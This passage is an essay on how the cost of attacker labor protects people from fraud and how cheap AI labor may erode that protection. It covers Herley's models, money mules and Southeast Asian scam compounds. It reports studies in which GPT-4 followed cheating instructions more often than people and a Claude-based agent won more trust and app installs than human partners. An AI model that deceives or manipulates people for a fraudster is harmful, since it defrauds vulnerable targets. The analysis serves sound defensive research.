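# Attacker effort as a hidden safeguard, and what cheap AI labor changes

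## How the cost of human effort protects people

Attacker labor is the human time a fraudster, blackmailer, stalker or extremist recruiter spends on each target. Someone has to choose the target, research them, write to them and keep the exchange going, sometimes for months. This time costs money, and the expense protects many people who have little other protection. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text and can now carry out long tasks with little supervision, do much of this work far more cheaply, so the protection may not last.

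A retired teacher with some savings might use her dog's name plus a number as the password for both her email and her bank account. Her public Facebook page names the dog and her sister. Anyone who spent a full afternoon trying could probably get into one of the accounts or talk her into a payment, but nobody has spent that long on her in her twenty years online.

Good defenses can't explain why most internet users come to little harm, because most neglect even basic precautions. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research has taken up this puzzle in several papers. "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" he asks in *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?* Part of the answer is that users far outnumber attackers. Textbook models of security pit one user, Alice, against one attacker, Mallory, who keeps trying until he runs out of methods, so Alice has to block them all. In *Security, Cyber-crime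 and Scale*, Herley (2016) points out that this cannot describe two billion users. Even if two million people attacked them for a living, there would be a thousand users for every attacker, and most users would never face an attacker like Mallory.

The rest of the answer is money. The dog's name might well open the teacher's bank account. But an attacker who wanted to live off dogs' names would need a million of them, and, according to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), finding them out would cost far more than they are worth. So attackers choose between care and reach. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the choice as one between depth and breadth: a criminal group can put great effort into one bank, or send one crude attack to millions of people, and it almost never manages both at once. Ransomware, malicious software that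 locks a computer's files until the owner pays, is crude in this sense. Its operators charge for the files because everyone wants their files back. On a given machine there may be something that the owner would pay more to keep quiet, but nobody reads through a million hard drives to find it. (In Herley's terms bulk spam is a scalable attack, and anything that needs work on each target is non-scalable.)

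### Costs that nobody designed as protection

The legal scholar Harry Surden had already named this kind of protection in an essay on privacy, *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). The essay observes that society limits unwanted behavior through law, prices, social norms, and physical and technical barriers, all of which work by making the act more burdensome. Some barriers are explicit, such as a fence put up by a landowner or encryption added to a file by a programmer. Others are latent, meaning that nobody set them up as a rule and they exist only because technology has not yet made the act easy. Surden calls these "latent structural constraints," shortened here to "latent constraints."

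One of Surden's examples is the paper court file. Court records are public, and some contain social security numbers and financial details. A person who wanted those details once had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through what could be thousands of pages, which was too tedious for anyone to do on a large scale. That protection disappeared when searchable copies went online, although no legislature had voted to remove it. Surden also mentions secretly sequencing someone's DNA to learn which diseases they are prone to, which in 2007 was too expensive to be a common worry. DNA sequencing has since become a standard example of a technology whose price collapsed.

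While it lasts, a latent constraint can be stronger than a law. A driver may decide that speeding is worth the risk of a fine, but he cannot exceed 100 miles an hour in a car that can't go any faster. Surden warns that such constraints tend to fail suddenly, and that lawmakers tend to notice only afterwards, because nobody has a reason to ask what prevents an act that hardly ever happens. Elsewhere in the essay he describes slow erosion. Both can be true, at least for attacks made for profit. The cost of an attack can fall for years with no visible effect because the attack still loses money. Once it becomes profitable, many people have a reason to try it at about the same time.

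Unlike access to Surden's court files, fraud and blackmail are already crimes, so cheap attacker labor doesn't change the law against them. But a law deters offenders only to the extent that they expect to be caught, and a fraudster who works under false names from another country may think the chance of that is close to zero. The effort an attack required probably protected someone like the teacher more than the criminal code did. Surden makes the general point that people can lose a good deal of protection when a barrier disappears, even if a law against the same act remains.

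### Where the attacker's time goes

An attacker has to find a target, research them, write to them, converse with them and persist. Finding someone on whom the attack would work is hard because a stranger cannot reliably tell who is gullible or lonely. The attacker then looks up the person's employer, relatives and bank, and the name of the school that answers a security question, and writes something that this person will believe.

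If the target replies, the attacker has to carry on a conversation. In the "Stuck in London" scam, which Herley gives as an example of labor-intensive fraud, a thief uses a stolen account to pose as its owner and tell the owner's friends that he is stranded abroad and needs money. When the friends ask questions, someone has to answer them in character. Finally, the attacker has to keep trying when the target goes silent or hesitates, for as long as the scam takes.

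Attacks differ in which of these tasks they need most. Spear-phishing, which means writing a deceptive message for one particular person, is mostly research and writing. In a personal essay, *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) estimates that it takes hours or days of work per victim, or hundreds of dollars, and argues that only high-value targets are worth the effort because most victims don't pay. Romance-baiting is nearly all conversation and persistence, as the fraudster builds affection over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. A stalker may write very little but persist for years.

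Labor is only part of what an attack requires. A thief who has a bank password still has to turn it into money that the bank can't take back. Herley stresses that this step, called cash-out, is much harder than it looks, and AI that writes well may not make it any easier.

### People who refuse, and people who talk

Conscience also stops some people from doing harmful work. Carlini writes that most people are not ruthless enough to be comfortable cheating the elderly out of their life savings. He also observes that an employee who carries out state surveillance may find it wrong, and then refuse or go to the press. For catastrophic crimes such as releasing a virus, he notes that a plan requiring several people's skills is fragile because each person who joins might go to the police.

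Both points also apply to ordinary crime. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a fraud ring has an independent 5 percent chance of talking in a given year. In a ring of twenty, the chance that at least one member talks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If software takes over the work of nineteen members, that chance drops to 5 percent.

Experiments suggest that machines have less of this reluctance than people do. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (2025) summarizes 13 studies by Nils Köbis and colleagues with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, participants roll a die and report the number, and higher numbers pay more. The researchers had people write instructions for an agent to report for them, then gave the instructions both to other people and to GPT-4, an LLM from 2023. When the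 instructions plainly asked for cheating, 42 percent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. The human agents could earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended, so many of them gave up money by staying honest.

Delegation also made the people giving the orders less honest. About 95 percent reported honestly when they did the task themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent did when they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

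The size of these gaps probably won't carry over to real crime. Misreporting a die roll is a minor wrong, and both people and current models would presumably refuse more often to help rob a pensioner. The direction seems more likely to hold, though Carlini overstates it when he writes that a ruthless LLM will never refuse. GPT-4 declined many of the tax requests, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse, watch for misuse and close accounts. This makes the company a risk to the criminal, somewhat like an accomplice who might inform the police. Carlini's better argument is that a model cannot verify who is asking or why, so a harmful request can look innocent.

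The maker of an open-weight model can't refuse or monitor its uses, because anyone can download the model and run it themselves. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less. If the gap stays that small, a company's refusals delay an attacker's access to a given ability by about a year.

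### The falling price of machine labor

An LLM running as an agent can carry out a task in many steps, including searching, reading what it finds, writing, waiting for a reply and answering it. These steps make up most of an attacker's labor. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Nearly all of them would presumably do ordinary work. Still, that is about as many agents as there were users in Herley's count, and his reassurance depended on there being far too few attackers to target every user.

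In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question; just under 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. They estimate that AI has been getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did.

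The 13-fold figure is an average, and the rate depends on how long ago models first reached a given score. The price of that performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate may be more relevant to attackers, since writing a plausible letter does not require the newest model. Even that rate is far faster than any fall in human wages. At 4.7-fold a year, a job that costs a dollar in computing today would cost about 21 cents after one year and under 5 cents after two. At the average rate, it would cost about 8 cents after one year and well under a cent after two.

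These figures don't measure the cost of fraud. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which involves winning a stranger's trust. Estimates also vary a good deal with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another. Researchers need to measure separately what each attack costs and whether it works.

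### Which frictions are worth keeping

The effort that kept people from searching through strangers' court files also kept them from searches that would have harmed nobody, so it would be a mistake for society to try to make everything laborious again. Surden calls such constraints over-inclusive and proposes that whatever replaces them follow a rule of "least constraint", which would hold back only the acts known to be harmful.

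The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reaches a similar view in *Levels of Friction*, an essay about inconvenience in general. He thinks friction is usually bad, because paperwork and phone calls waste time and leave useful things undone, and he would gladly hand them to an AI. But he calls some frictions "load bearing", meaning that other arrangements depend on them. Applying for jobs used to be annoying enough that an employer could advertise a post and read what came in. Now that software writes the applications, he argues, a public portal for programming jobs is close to useless, even if no applicant means any harm. He also counts the trouble of committing fraud or blackmail among these frictions. A complete defense against a determined fraudster is impractical, so people rely on fraud being enough trouble that he doesn't bother.

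Mowshowitz also considers what friction wastes. Where friction is necessary, he prefers a fee to an hour on hold, because somebody at least receives the fee, while the hour is lost to everyone. Attacker labor was unusually good by this standard, because most of the wasted hours were the attacker's own. Deliberate substitutes will rarely fall so heavily on attackers and so lightly on everyone else. A delay on bank transfers or a charge for writing to strangers also burdens people with honest business, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much more it burdens attackers.

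Surden ends his essay by advising policymakers to identify the cost that a new technology reduces, work out which unwanted acts that cost was limiting, and look for another way to limit them without restricting benign uses. The cost that cheap AI labor reduces is the attacker's time. The remaining questions are which harms change most when attacks take less of that time, and what can replace the protection it gave.

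## The economics of attacking one person at a time: the Nigerian letter

How well an attacker's costs protect someone depends on what each attempt costs, what a success brings in, and how many people the attack would work on. Over several papers, Herley models these quantities using little more than school algebra. The model shows when an attacker should go after everybody and when he should pick his targets. It also offers a possible explanation for why so many fraudulent letters about trapped millions claim to come from Nigeria.

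### Costs that grow and costs that don't

The model starts from the distinction between scalable attacks, such as bulk spam, and non-scalable attacks, which need work on each target. Doubling the number of people attacked doubles the takings from either kind, but it also doubles the cost of a non-scalable attack while adding very little to the cost of a scalable one. A spammer who doubles his mailing therefore more than doubles his profit, while a con artist who telephones people one at a time only doubles his. Herley observes that most types of attack are non-scalable, although most of the attacks people notice are scalable.

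Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) quantifies the difference using a real spam campaign run from a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Researchers had quietly replaced the links in some of the emails to count the sales. SC Magazine reported that almost 350 million emails over 26 days produced 28 sales, which would have brought in $2,731.88. Herley had no figure for the campaign's cost, so he assumed that it broke even and cost about $2,800. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the same money would pay for an hour's work on each of 386 targets.

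That gives the spammer about 900,000 times the reach, but the spam sold to only one recipient in 12.5 million. To take in $2,800 from the same $100 product, the patient seller would need 28 buyers among his 386 prospects, or about 7 percent. A persuasive person might manage that, but he would have earned only the minimum wage. Herley concludes that anyone who works on one target at a time should avoid the market for small sums and look for people worth far more than average. This works only if such people exist and the attacker can identify them.

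The spammer could also try to become more persuasive. Herley cites an experiment with phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Generic emails fooled 16 percent of recipients and personalized ones fooled 72 percent, or 4.5 times as many. Herley calculates that if personalization improved the spam campaign by the same factor, it would be profitable only if it added less than about $0.00002 to the cost of each message. His inputs give a slightly higher limit, because the spam emails brought in $0.000008 each and multiplying that by 4.5 adds $0.000028. Both limits are a few thousandths of a cent per message, too little to pay a person to write it.

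But this limit applies to spam that earns almost nothing, and it rises with the revenue per message. A fraud that takes $2,000 from one recipient in 100,000 earns 2 cents a message. The same 4.5-fold improvement would raise that to 9 cents, so the sender could spend up to 7 cents personalizing each message. Whether an AI-personalized email is worth its measured price therefore depends on the fraud it is used for.

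### When it pays to attack everyone

Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) models attacks where each attempt costs something. A person is a viable target if the attack would yield money from them, and the density, d, is the share of viable targets in the population. Attacking a viable target brings the attacker a net gain of G, while attacking anyone else brings in nothing and costs him C, the per-target cost.

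If he attacks all N people in a population, dN of them yield G each and the other (1 − d)N cost him C each. His profit is

N × [dG − (1 − d)C],

which is above zero only if

d > C/(G + C).

When 1 percent of people are viable, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. If C is practically zero, almost any density is enough, so spammers send to everyone.

The same rule applies to a single person. An attacker who thinks someone has probability p of being viable should go ahead if p exceeds C/(G + C). If an attempt costs $20 (C) and a success brings in $2,000 (G), p must be above about 1 in 100. If an attempt costs 20 cents, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000, which an ordinary stranger might well meet.

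Herley counts a target as viable only if the attacker can get the money out and keep it. Wealth alone isn't enough, since attackers could then find viable targets by reading the Forbes rich list.

### Choosing whom to attack

An attacker who can't try everyone has to choose his targets, and he will sometimes choose badly. Someone he works on who never pays is a false positive, like a healthy patient whose medical test finds a disease. He can also pass over someone who would have paid, which is a false negative.

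Suppose the attacker combines everything he can observe about people, such as where they live and work, into one score, and attacks everyone who scores above some cutoff. With a very high cutoff, he attacks only the likeliest prospects and misses most of the viable people. As he lowers it, he reaches more of them, but also more and more people who will waste his time. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of viable people he attacks against the share of everyone else he attacks, for every possible cutoff. It runs from the bottom left, where he attacks nobody, to the top right, where he attacks everybody, climbing steeply at first and then flattening because the best prospects come first.

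The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the score separates viable people from non-viable ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen viable person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-viable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

To find the most profitable cutoff, imagine lowering it slightly. This brings in a few more viable people, worth G each, and some others, who cost C each. The attacker should keep lowering it until the extra gain only just covers the extra cost. Since viable people make up a share d of the population and the others 1 − d, he reaches this point where the slope of the curve equals

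((1 − d)/d) × (C/G).

Herley calls this the optimal operating point. When attempts are expensive or viable targets are rare, the slope is steep, which means a high cutoff, so the attacker pursues fewer people.

As viable people become rarer, the number of victims falls even faster. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs, and the AUC is 0.9. If one person in ten is viable, the attacker's best policy catches 8.18 percent of the population. If one in a hundred is viable, it catches 0.34 percent, so a tenfold drop in viable people reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

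People are therefore safer when their weaknesses differ. Herley takes the one-in-a-hundred case and splits the viable people into 20 equal groups, each open to a different trick. The share of viable people worth attacking drops from 34 percent to about 2 percent. Suppose one person uses her dog's name as a password, another uses his football team and a third uses a wedding date. All three are careless, but each habit may be too rare to be worth exploiting.

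This protection depends on each trick needing its own campaign. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Dinei Florêncio and Herley explain why this is usually so. Someone who attacks a crowd with a single method has to overcome the crowd's combined precautions, so careful people protect careless ones. Someone who attacks an individual can look for that person's weakest point, but this takes far more effort per person. An AI agent that read about each person and chose a trick to suit them could treat Herley's 20 groups as one large group. If such agents become cheap enough, careless people will lose the protection they get from careful ones.

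Herley also doubts that attackers can build good scores for rare victims. Mammography has decades of data behind it and, in the figures he quotes, still flags 6.5 percent of women who don't have cancer in order to catch 94 percent of those who do. An attacker has only his own past victims to learn from, so he has to find victims in order to learn how to find them. Clues also lose their value as victims become rarer. A set of clues that makes someone 90 percent likely to be viable when one person in 100 is viable makes them less than 1 percent likely when the figure is one in 100,000. (Herley prints 0.09 percent, but he uses an approximation that fails at such high probabilities; the exact answer is about 0.9 percent.)

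### The same fraud at $20 and at 20 cents

Suppose a fraud nets $2,000 from a viable target, and one person in 1,000 is viable in a population of a million. The attacker's scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for non-viable people and 1.81 for viable people, which gives an AUC of 0.9. An attempt costs $20 when a person does the work. Now suppose software cuts this to 20 cents and changes nothing else.

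| | $20 an attempt | 20 cents an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Density above which attacking everyone pays | 1 in 101 | 1 in 10,001 |
| Slope at the best operating point | 9.99 | 0.0999 |
| Share of viable people approached | 35.8% (358 people) | 98.5% (985 people) |
| Share of others approached | 1.5% (about 14,800) | 64.2% (about 642,000) |
| Profit | about $421,000 | about $1.84 million |

When each approach costs $20, an attacker who approached all million people would lose about $18 million, so he picks the few who look most promising. At 20 cents, he approaches nearly two thirds of the population. The number of victims almost triples, and the number of people he approaches without success rises 43-fold. The higher cost had protected the 627 additional victims, who would always have paid if approached but didn't look promising enough to try.

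At 20 cents an attempt, the attacker's skill at choosing targets also matters much less. If he skipped the scoring and approached everyone, he would still make about $1.80 million, only 2 percent less. Herley's argument that good scores are hard to build is therefore reassuring only while attempts are expensive. The change is gradual in this example. At $2 an attempt, the attacker approaches 82 percent of viable people and 18 percent of the rest.

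When attempts are expensive, an attacker can also run out of money through bad luck. Herley imagines one who has $10,000 and spends $20 per attempt on a fraud where a success pays 1,000 times what a failure costs. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that all 500 fail, leaving him broke without a single victim, is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent. Herley infers that real attackers will be much more cautious than the formula implies.

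He overstates the danger somewhat, since 1 in 1,000 is the chance of success with the least promising person worth attacking, and the average target is more promising. With the score used above and one viable person in 10,000, the average chance is about 1 in 414, and the risk of 500 straight failures falls to about 30 percent. That is still enough to put off a beginner. But at 20 cents an attempt, the same $10,000 buys 50,000 attempts, which would almost never all fail. The beginner can also afford enough failures to learn which people are worth approaching.

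### Why the letter is absurd

The Nigerian letter offers a stranger a share in a hidden fortune and later asks for money to release it. The scam has been a joke for years, yet 51 percent of the emails in an online scam catalog that Herley consulted named Nigeria as the source of the funds, and another 34 percent named another West African country. He finds it odd that scammers who invent a dead general and a secret deposit box don't also claim to be from somewhere else, such as Portugal. Stupidity is a poor explanation, since the fraud takes inventiveness and skill at manipulation.

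Herley's answer depends on the fraud having two stages that take very different amounts of effort. Sending the letter to millions of people takes almost none, but each person who replies requires a long correspondence and sometimes telephone calls. The sender wastes the most time on people who write back, ask questions for weeks, and then decide not to pay after talking to a sensible relative. He can't tell in advance who is gullible, so he needs a way to make gullible people identify themselves. An absurd letter does this because anyone who has seen one before, or who looks it up, drops out before taking up his time.

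As a hypothetical example, suppose a plausible letter draws 1,000 replies, 20 of which lead to a payment, and an absurd letter draws 100 replies, 15 of which lead to a payment. Each payment nets $2,000, and each fruitless correspondence costs $20 in labor. The plausible letter then earns $40,000 less $19,600, or $20,400. The absurd letter has five fewer victims but earns $30,000 less $1,700, or $28,300.

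At 20 cents a correspondence, the order reverses, with the plausible letter earning about $39,800 and the absurd one just under $30,000. The two earn the same when a correspondence costs about $11. If Herley is right, fraudsters who hand the conversation over to software should start writing more believable letters, and their targets will lose a warning sign that labor costs had forced senders to give.

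Herley argues for this explanation from economics but doesn't test it. His paper reports no comparison of replies to different letters and no evidence from the senders. The senders may simply copy letters that seem to have worked, which would preserve an absurd text without anyone having thought about false positives. This would not refute Herley, who expects attackers to find the profitable strategy mostly by trial and error, but it makes the letters weak evidence of calculation. The underlying point about effort is more secure, because it requires only that fruitless conversations take a lot of work. For the same reason, people who pose as victims to waste a scammer's time can do him real damage.

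### Getting the money out

Cheap labor lowers C, but a target is still not viable if cash-out fails. Stolen bank passwords are the best-studied case. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation E limits a customer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that if a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, any dishonest customer could double her savings by sending them to another account of her own, reporting a theft and having the bank repay her. Banks can offer the guarantee only because they can usually reverse a transfer that requires only a password.

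So the thief looks for a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money and passes it on, often believing that this is a real job. In an example from Florêncio and Herley's *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), the thief moves $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule keeps $900 as commission and signs for an irreversible transfer of the other $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union. When the fraud is discovered, the victim gets her $9,000 back and the bank takes $9,000 from the mule. In effect, the thief has robbed the mule of $8,100. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

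Mules were much scarcer than passwords. Researchers who watched a single botnet for ten days found 8,310 banking passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handle one transfer. Emptying every account the botnet exposed would therefore have taken about 300,000 new mules a year. Cisco estimated that stolen credentials might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1.

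Mule recruitment thus probably limited how much money thieves could take. Florêncio and Herley conclude that a small fall in password theft would not reduce fraud at all. By the same reasoning, a rise in password theft would not increase fraud much, and AI that only made phishing cheaper would add to the stolen passwords that thieves already could not use.

Phishers' choice of targets fits this explanation. In 2007, 40 percent of phishing sites imitated PayPal, which exists to send money to strangers. The four largest American investment firms managed trillions of dollars but together attracted less than 1 percent of phishing attacks. One of them, Fidelity, protected its customers' accounts with only a username and password, so stronger logins can't explain why phishers left it alone. They did so because it was harder to get money out of a savings account.

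The evidence from underground markets is weaker. Sellers asked for 5 percent or less of an account's balance, and Florêncio and Herley take this as a sign that emptying the account is the valuable part of the work. But these are asking prices in a market full of cheats, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of an observed, completed sale. In earlier work they had blamed the low prices on cheating, and the two explanations may both be true. All of this evidence also concerns American consumer accounts around 2010, and they make no claim about other settings.

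AI could still ease this bottleneck, because recruiting a mule takes persuasion. The recruiter advertises a job, answers questions and hurries the new employee along, and software can do all of that. Each mule's account would still be useful for only a transfer or two before the bank steps in. Some frauds don't need a mule. When a victim of the Nigerian letter wires the money himself, he makes the irreversible payment a mule would otherwise make, so the thief doesn't need anyone else's account to make the payment final.

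### Attackers who don't fit the formula

The formula assumes an attacker who wants money and gives up when he is losing it. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude revenge, jealousy, curiosity and the wish for fame. A man who wants to frighten his former wife doesn't care how many other women would be easier to frighten. He already knows who his target is, so he has no false positives, and the density of viable targets is irrelevant. His time still limits how much he can do to her, but that limit depends on how determined he is, so it can't be calculated from profit.

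The formula also leaves out competition between attackers. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* illustrates this with the dog's-name password. Suppose that 1 percent of people use their dog's name as their bank password, that 1 percent have a dog whose name a program can find online, and that 1 percent have a bank username that it can find. If these facts are independent, the trick opens one account in a million. If 100 attackers try it, they all reach the same accounts and have to share the money. *Small World*, a later paper, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone, and that the problem worsens as victims become rarer. A victim's loss is no smaller when attackers have to share it.

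Defenders also react when a type of theft becomes common. Florêncio and Herley observe that browsers add warnings, hosting companies take down malicious sites faster and banks look harder for fraud. Even inexperienced users grow wary after enough bad emails. Meanwhile, new thieves keep arriving until the theft pays no better than their other options. The $1.84 million in the worked example is therefore what an attacker might make before anyone copied or reacted to the attack.

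Competition of this kind can eliminate the profits from fraud without reducing the amount of fraud. Newcomers stop arriving when the average attempt brings in no more than it costs. If the cost of an attempt falls from $20 to 20 cents, they can keep arriving until the average return is 20 cents instead of $20, and by then they will probably have approached far more people.

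## Romance scams: the compounds of Southeast Asia

Romance-baiting takes more of an attacker's time than almost any other fraud, because the attacker sends daily messages for weeks before asking for money. By Herley's arithmetic, such a fraud should be rare and aimed only at the rich. Yet criminal gangs in Southeast Asia run it as an industry, alongside other frauds, from compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. As many as 300,000 people work there, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). Many answered fake advertisements for well-paid jobs and now defraud strangers under threat of violence.

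In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how the compounds organize this work. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking, and 30 had senior or specialized roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe, so the sample leaves out workers who were still in danger.

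### Who does the work

The fraud has three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the first, low-level workers contact many strangers through dating profiles or texts that seem meant for someone else. They have to learn each target's age, job, family background and investment experience within the first few exchanges, and their team then decides whether to continue.

Low-level workers also build the target's trust. For weeks or months they write to the target every day, posing as someone attractive and self-made who only gradually mentions investing. They don't need to be good at conversation, because the gang trains them and supplies scripts. If the target asks for a video call, the gang uses a stand-in or face-swapping software.

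Once the target trusts this invented person, the worker hands the account to senior staff, who persuade the target to deposit money on a fake trading site. The site displays large profits, and the staff often allow a small withdrawal to make it seem honest. Then they press for bigger deposits. If the target tries to withdraw the money, they invent fees and freeze the target's trading account. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described such handovers, and one worker said he didn't know how the gang took the money, because another team always had the account by then.

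In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff, or roughly 260 people, worked on first contact and trust-building. The remaining 40 or so handled extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems. These figures cover only one division, but Gressel and colleagues checked the insiders' accounts of it against staffing data that its personnel department confirmed. The gang mostly needs hours of conversation, and equipment is cheap by comparison. One worker had heard that a copy of a fake trading site cost a little over $200.

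Because those hours are limited, operators soon drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep voicing doubts or don't warm to the character. They are applying Herley's cutoff, but only after sending each target a few messages. Cheaper conversation would lower the cutoff, so it would mostly endanger people the gangs now consider a waste of time, such as a skeptical man with modest savings.

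### What a captive worker costs

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT every day, for polishing their writing, translating, and drafting replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35 percent described pilots that went further, such as one worker using AI to answer several targets at once. Some compounds had bots send the opening greetings, but nobody reported AI running the whole trust-building stage or the whole fraud. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for access that lets software call an AI model directly.

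Coercion had already removed much of the safeguard of attacker effort before AI could. The time a scam takes protects people only if the attacker has to spend his own time or pay for someone else's, and these gangs force other people to do the work. Scherling (2026) reports in *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* that trafficked workers have to defraud people for up to 19 hours a day. Force also overcomes the reluctance that keeps most people out of this work. When one captive told his team leader that he could not scam anyone, the leader answered that the company had spent so much to bring him to Cambodia that he had to pay it back.

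The gang has to pay for captive workers' recruitment, transport, food and dormitories, and for the protection of local officials. But it also makes money from the captives. It overcharges them for amenities, and one said he was billed for "breathing seaside air." Another's family paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar. Some captives may therefore bring in more through charges and ransom than the gang spends on them, and it couldn't collect a ransom for an AI model.

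Gressel and colleagues give no figures for the insiders' cost comparison, so nobody can simply update it. But for the writing alone, falling prices have probably reversed it. At the slower rate Roodman and Bye measured, the price of the same AI performance falls 4.7-fold a year, or about tenfold in 18 months. At their average rate, it falls about 47-fold over the same period. If AI access cost twice as much as a captive in mid-2025, it would cost about a fifth as much by the end of 2026, even at the slower rate. At that rate, captives would still be cheaper only if AI had cost more than ten times as much in mid-2025.

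That calculation leaves out the engineers a gang would need and the accounts it would lose when AI companies ban them. It also assumes that the skill of charming a stranger gets cheaper at the same rate as answering science questions. On the other hand, many workers already drafted messages with AI for free. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Kenyan man held captive in the KK Park compound in Myanmar describes a room of hundreds of forced laborers, many of whom wrote their messages with the free version of ChatGPT. Replacing the person who copied each message from one window to another still cost money.

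Labor may also be getting more expensive. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that after the crackdown began in July 2025, gangs scattered to hotels and apartments in several countries, and that they now seem to rely less on trafficking victims and more on people who apply for the jobs. One advertisement from October 2026 offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model in Pakistan, apparently for video calls. People who only type presumably earn far less, but a gang still has to pay them. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000 to start, because the founders can buy databases, scripts and money laundering as services. A small crew that pays wages and has no guards has more reason than a compound to use software for the typing.

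### Seven days with two strangers

Price matters only if AI can do the job, which Gressel and colleagues tested for the trust-building stage. They recruited 36 volunteers from one university's community and affiliated networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten of the rest withdrew, which left 22 people from 12 countries. For seven days, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners on WhatsApp. The researchers told participants that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

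The human partners were recruits from the university who had six hours of training. They and the AI followed similar week-long plans, which the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks but kept platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted and felt close to each partner.

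Participants trusted the AI more than the human. If they had trusted both equally, a difference this large in the overall trust score would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher on the partner's reliability and on trust in online conversation, but those differences were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Participants sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages. When the partners suggested an app, 46 percent of participants (roughly ten people) installed the AI's and 18 percent (roughly four) installed the human's.

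With so few participants, the app result is less certain than the trust result. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 3 percent of the time. If one of the four installed only the human's app, the figure rises to about 7 percent. Gressel and colleagues attribute the ten withdrawals to lack of time or interest, not distress, but a target who loses interest in a real scam has escaped it. Counting all ten as refusals would lower the two installation rates to about 31 and 13 percent.

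The two partners also recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the AI suggested a productivity app that its character had been mentioning since the fifth day and had supposedly helped a friend improve. Some participants may have preferred the productivity app, or wanted to do a friend a favor, without being any more trusting. They also risked no money, and because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, participants could reasonably assume that a university backed the request. People who would try an app under those conditions might still refuse to send their savings to a stranger.

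How the AI would compare with a real scammer is harder to judge, because the human partners were novices. Gressel and colleagues expect a syndicate's workers to do better after months of practice under coercion, which would shrink or eliminate the AI's lead. But a compound worker has to divide his attention among dozens of targets. Part of the AI's advantage may have come from answering attentively whenever someone wrote, and a gang that used it would benefit in the same way.

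Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. After the researchers told them that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result may also mean that people notice the signs but don't act on them until they have a reason to compare.

The experiment is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a week-long friendship with people who didn't expect a machine, at least as well as briefly trained amateurs could. It is weak evidence about how much money such a model could steal. It also doesn't cover the first contact, when many targets never reply, because the participants had agreed to chat. A week may be more realistic than it sounds, since at least one compound gave its workers only four days.

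### Fifty thousand people in a month

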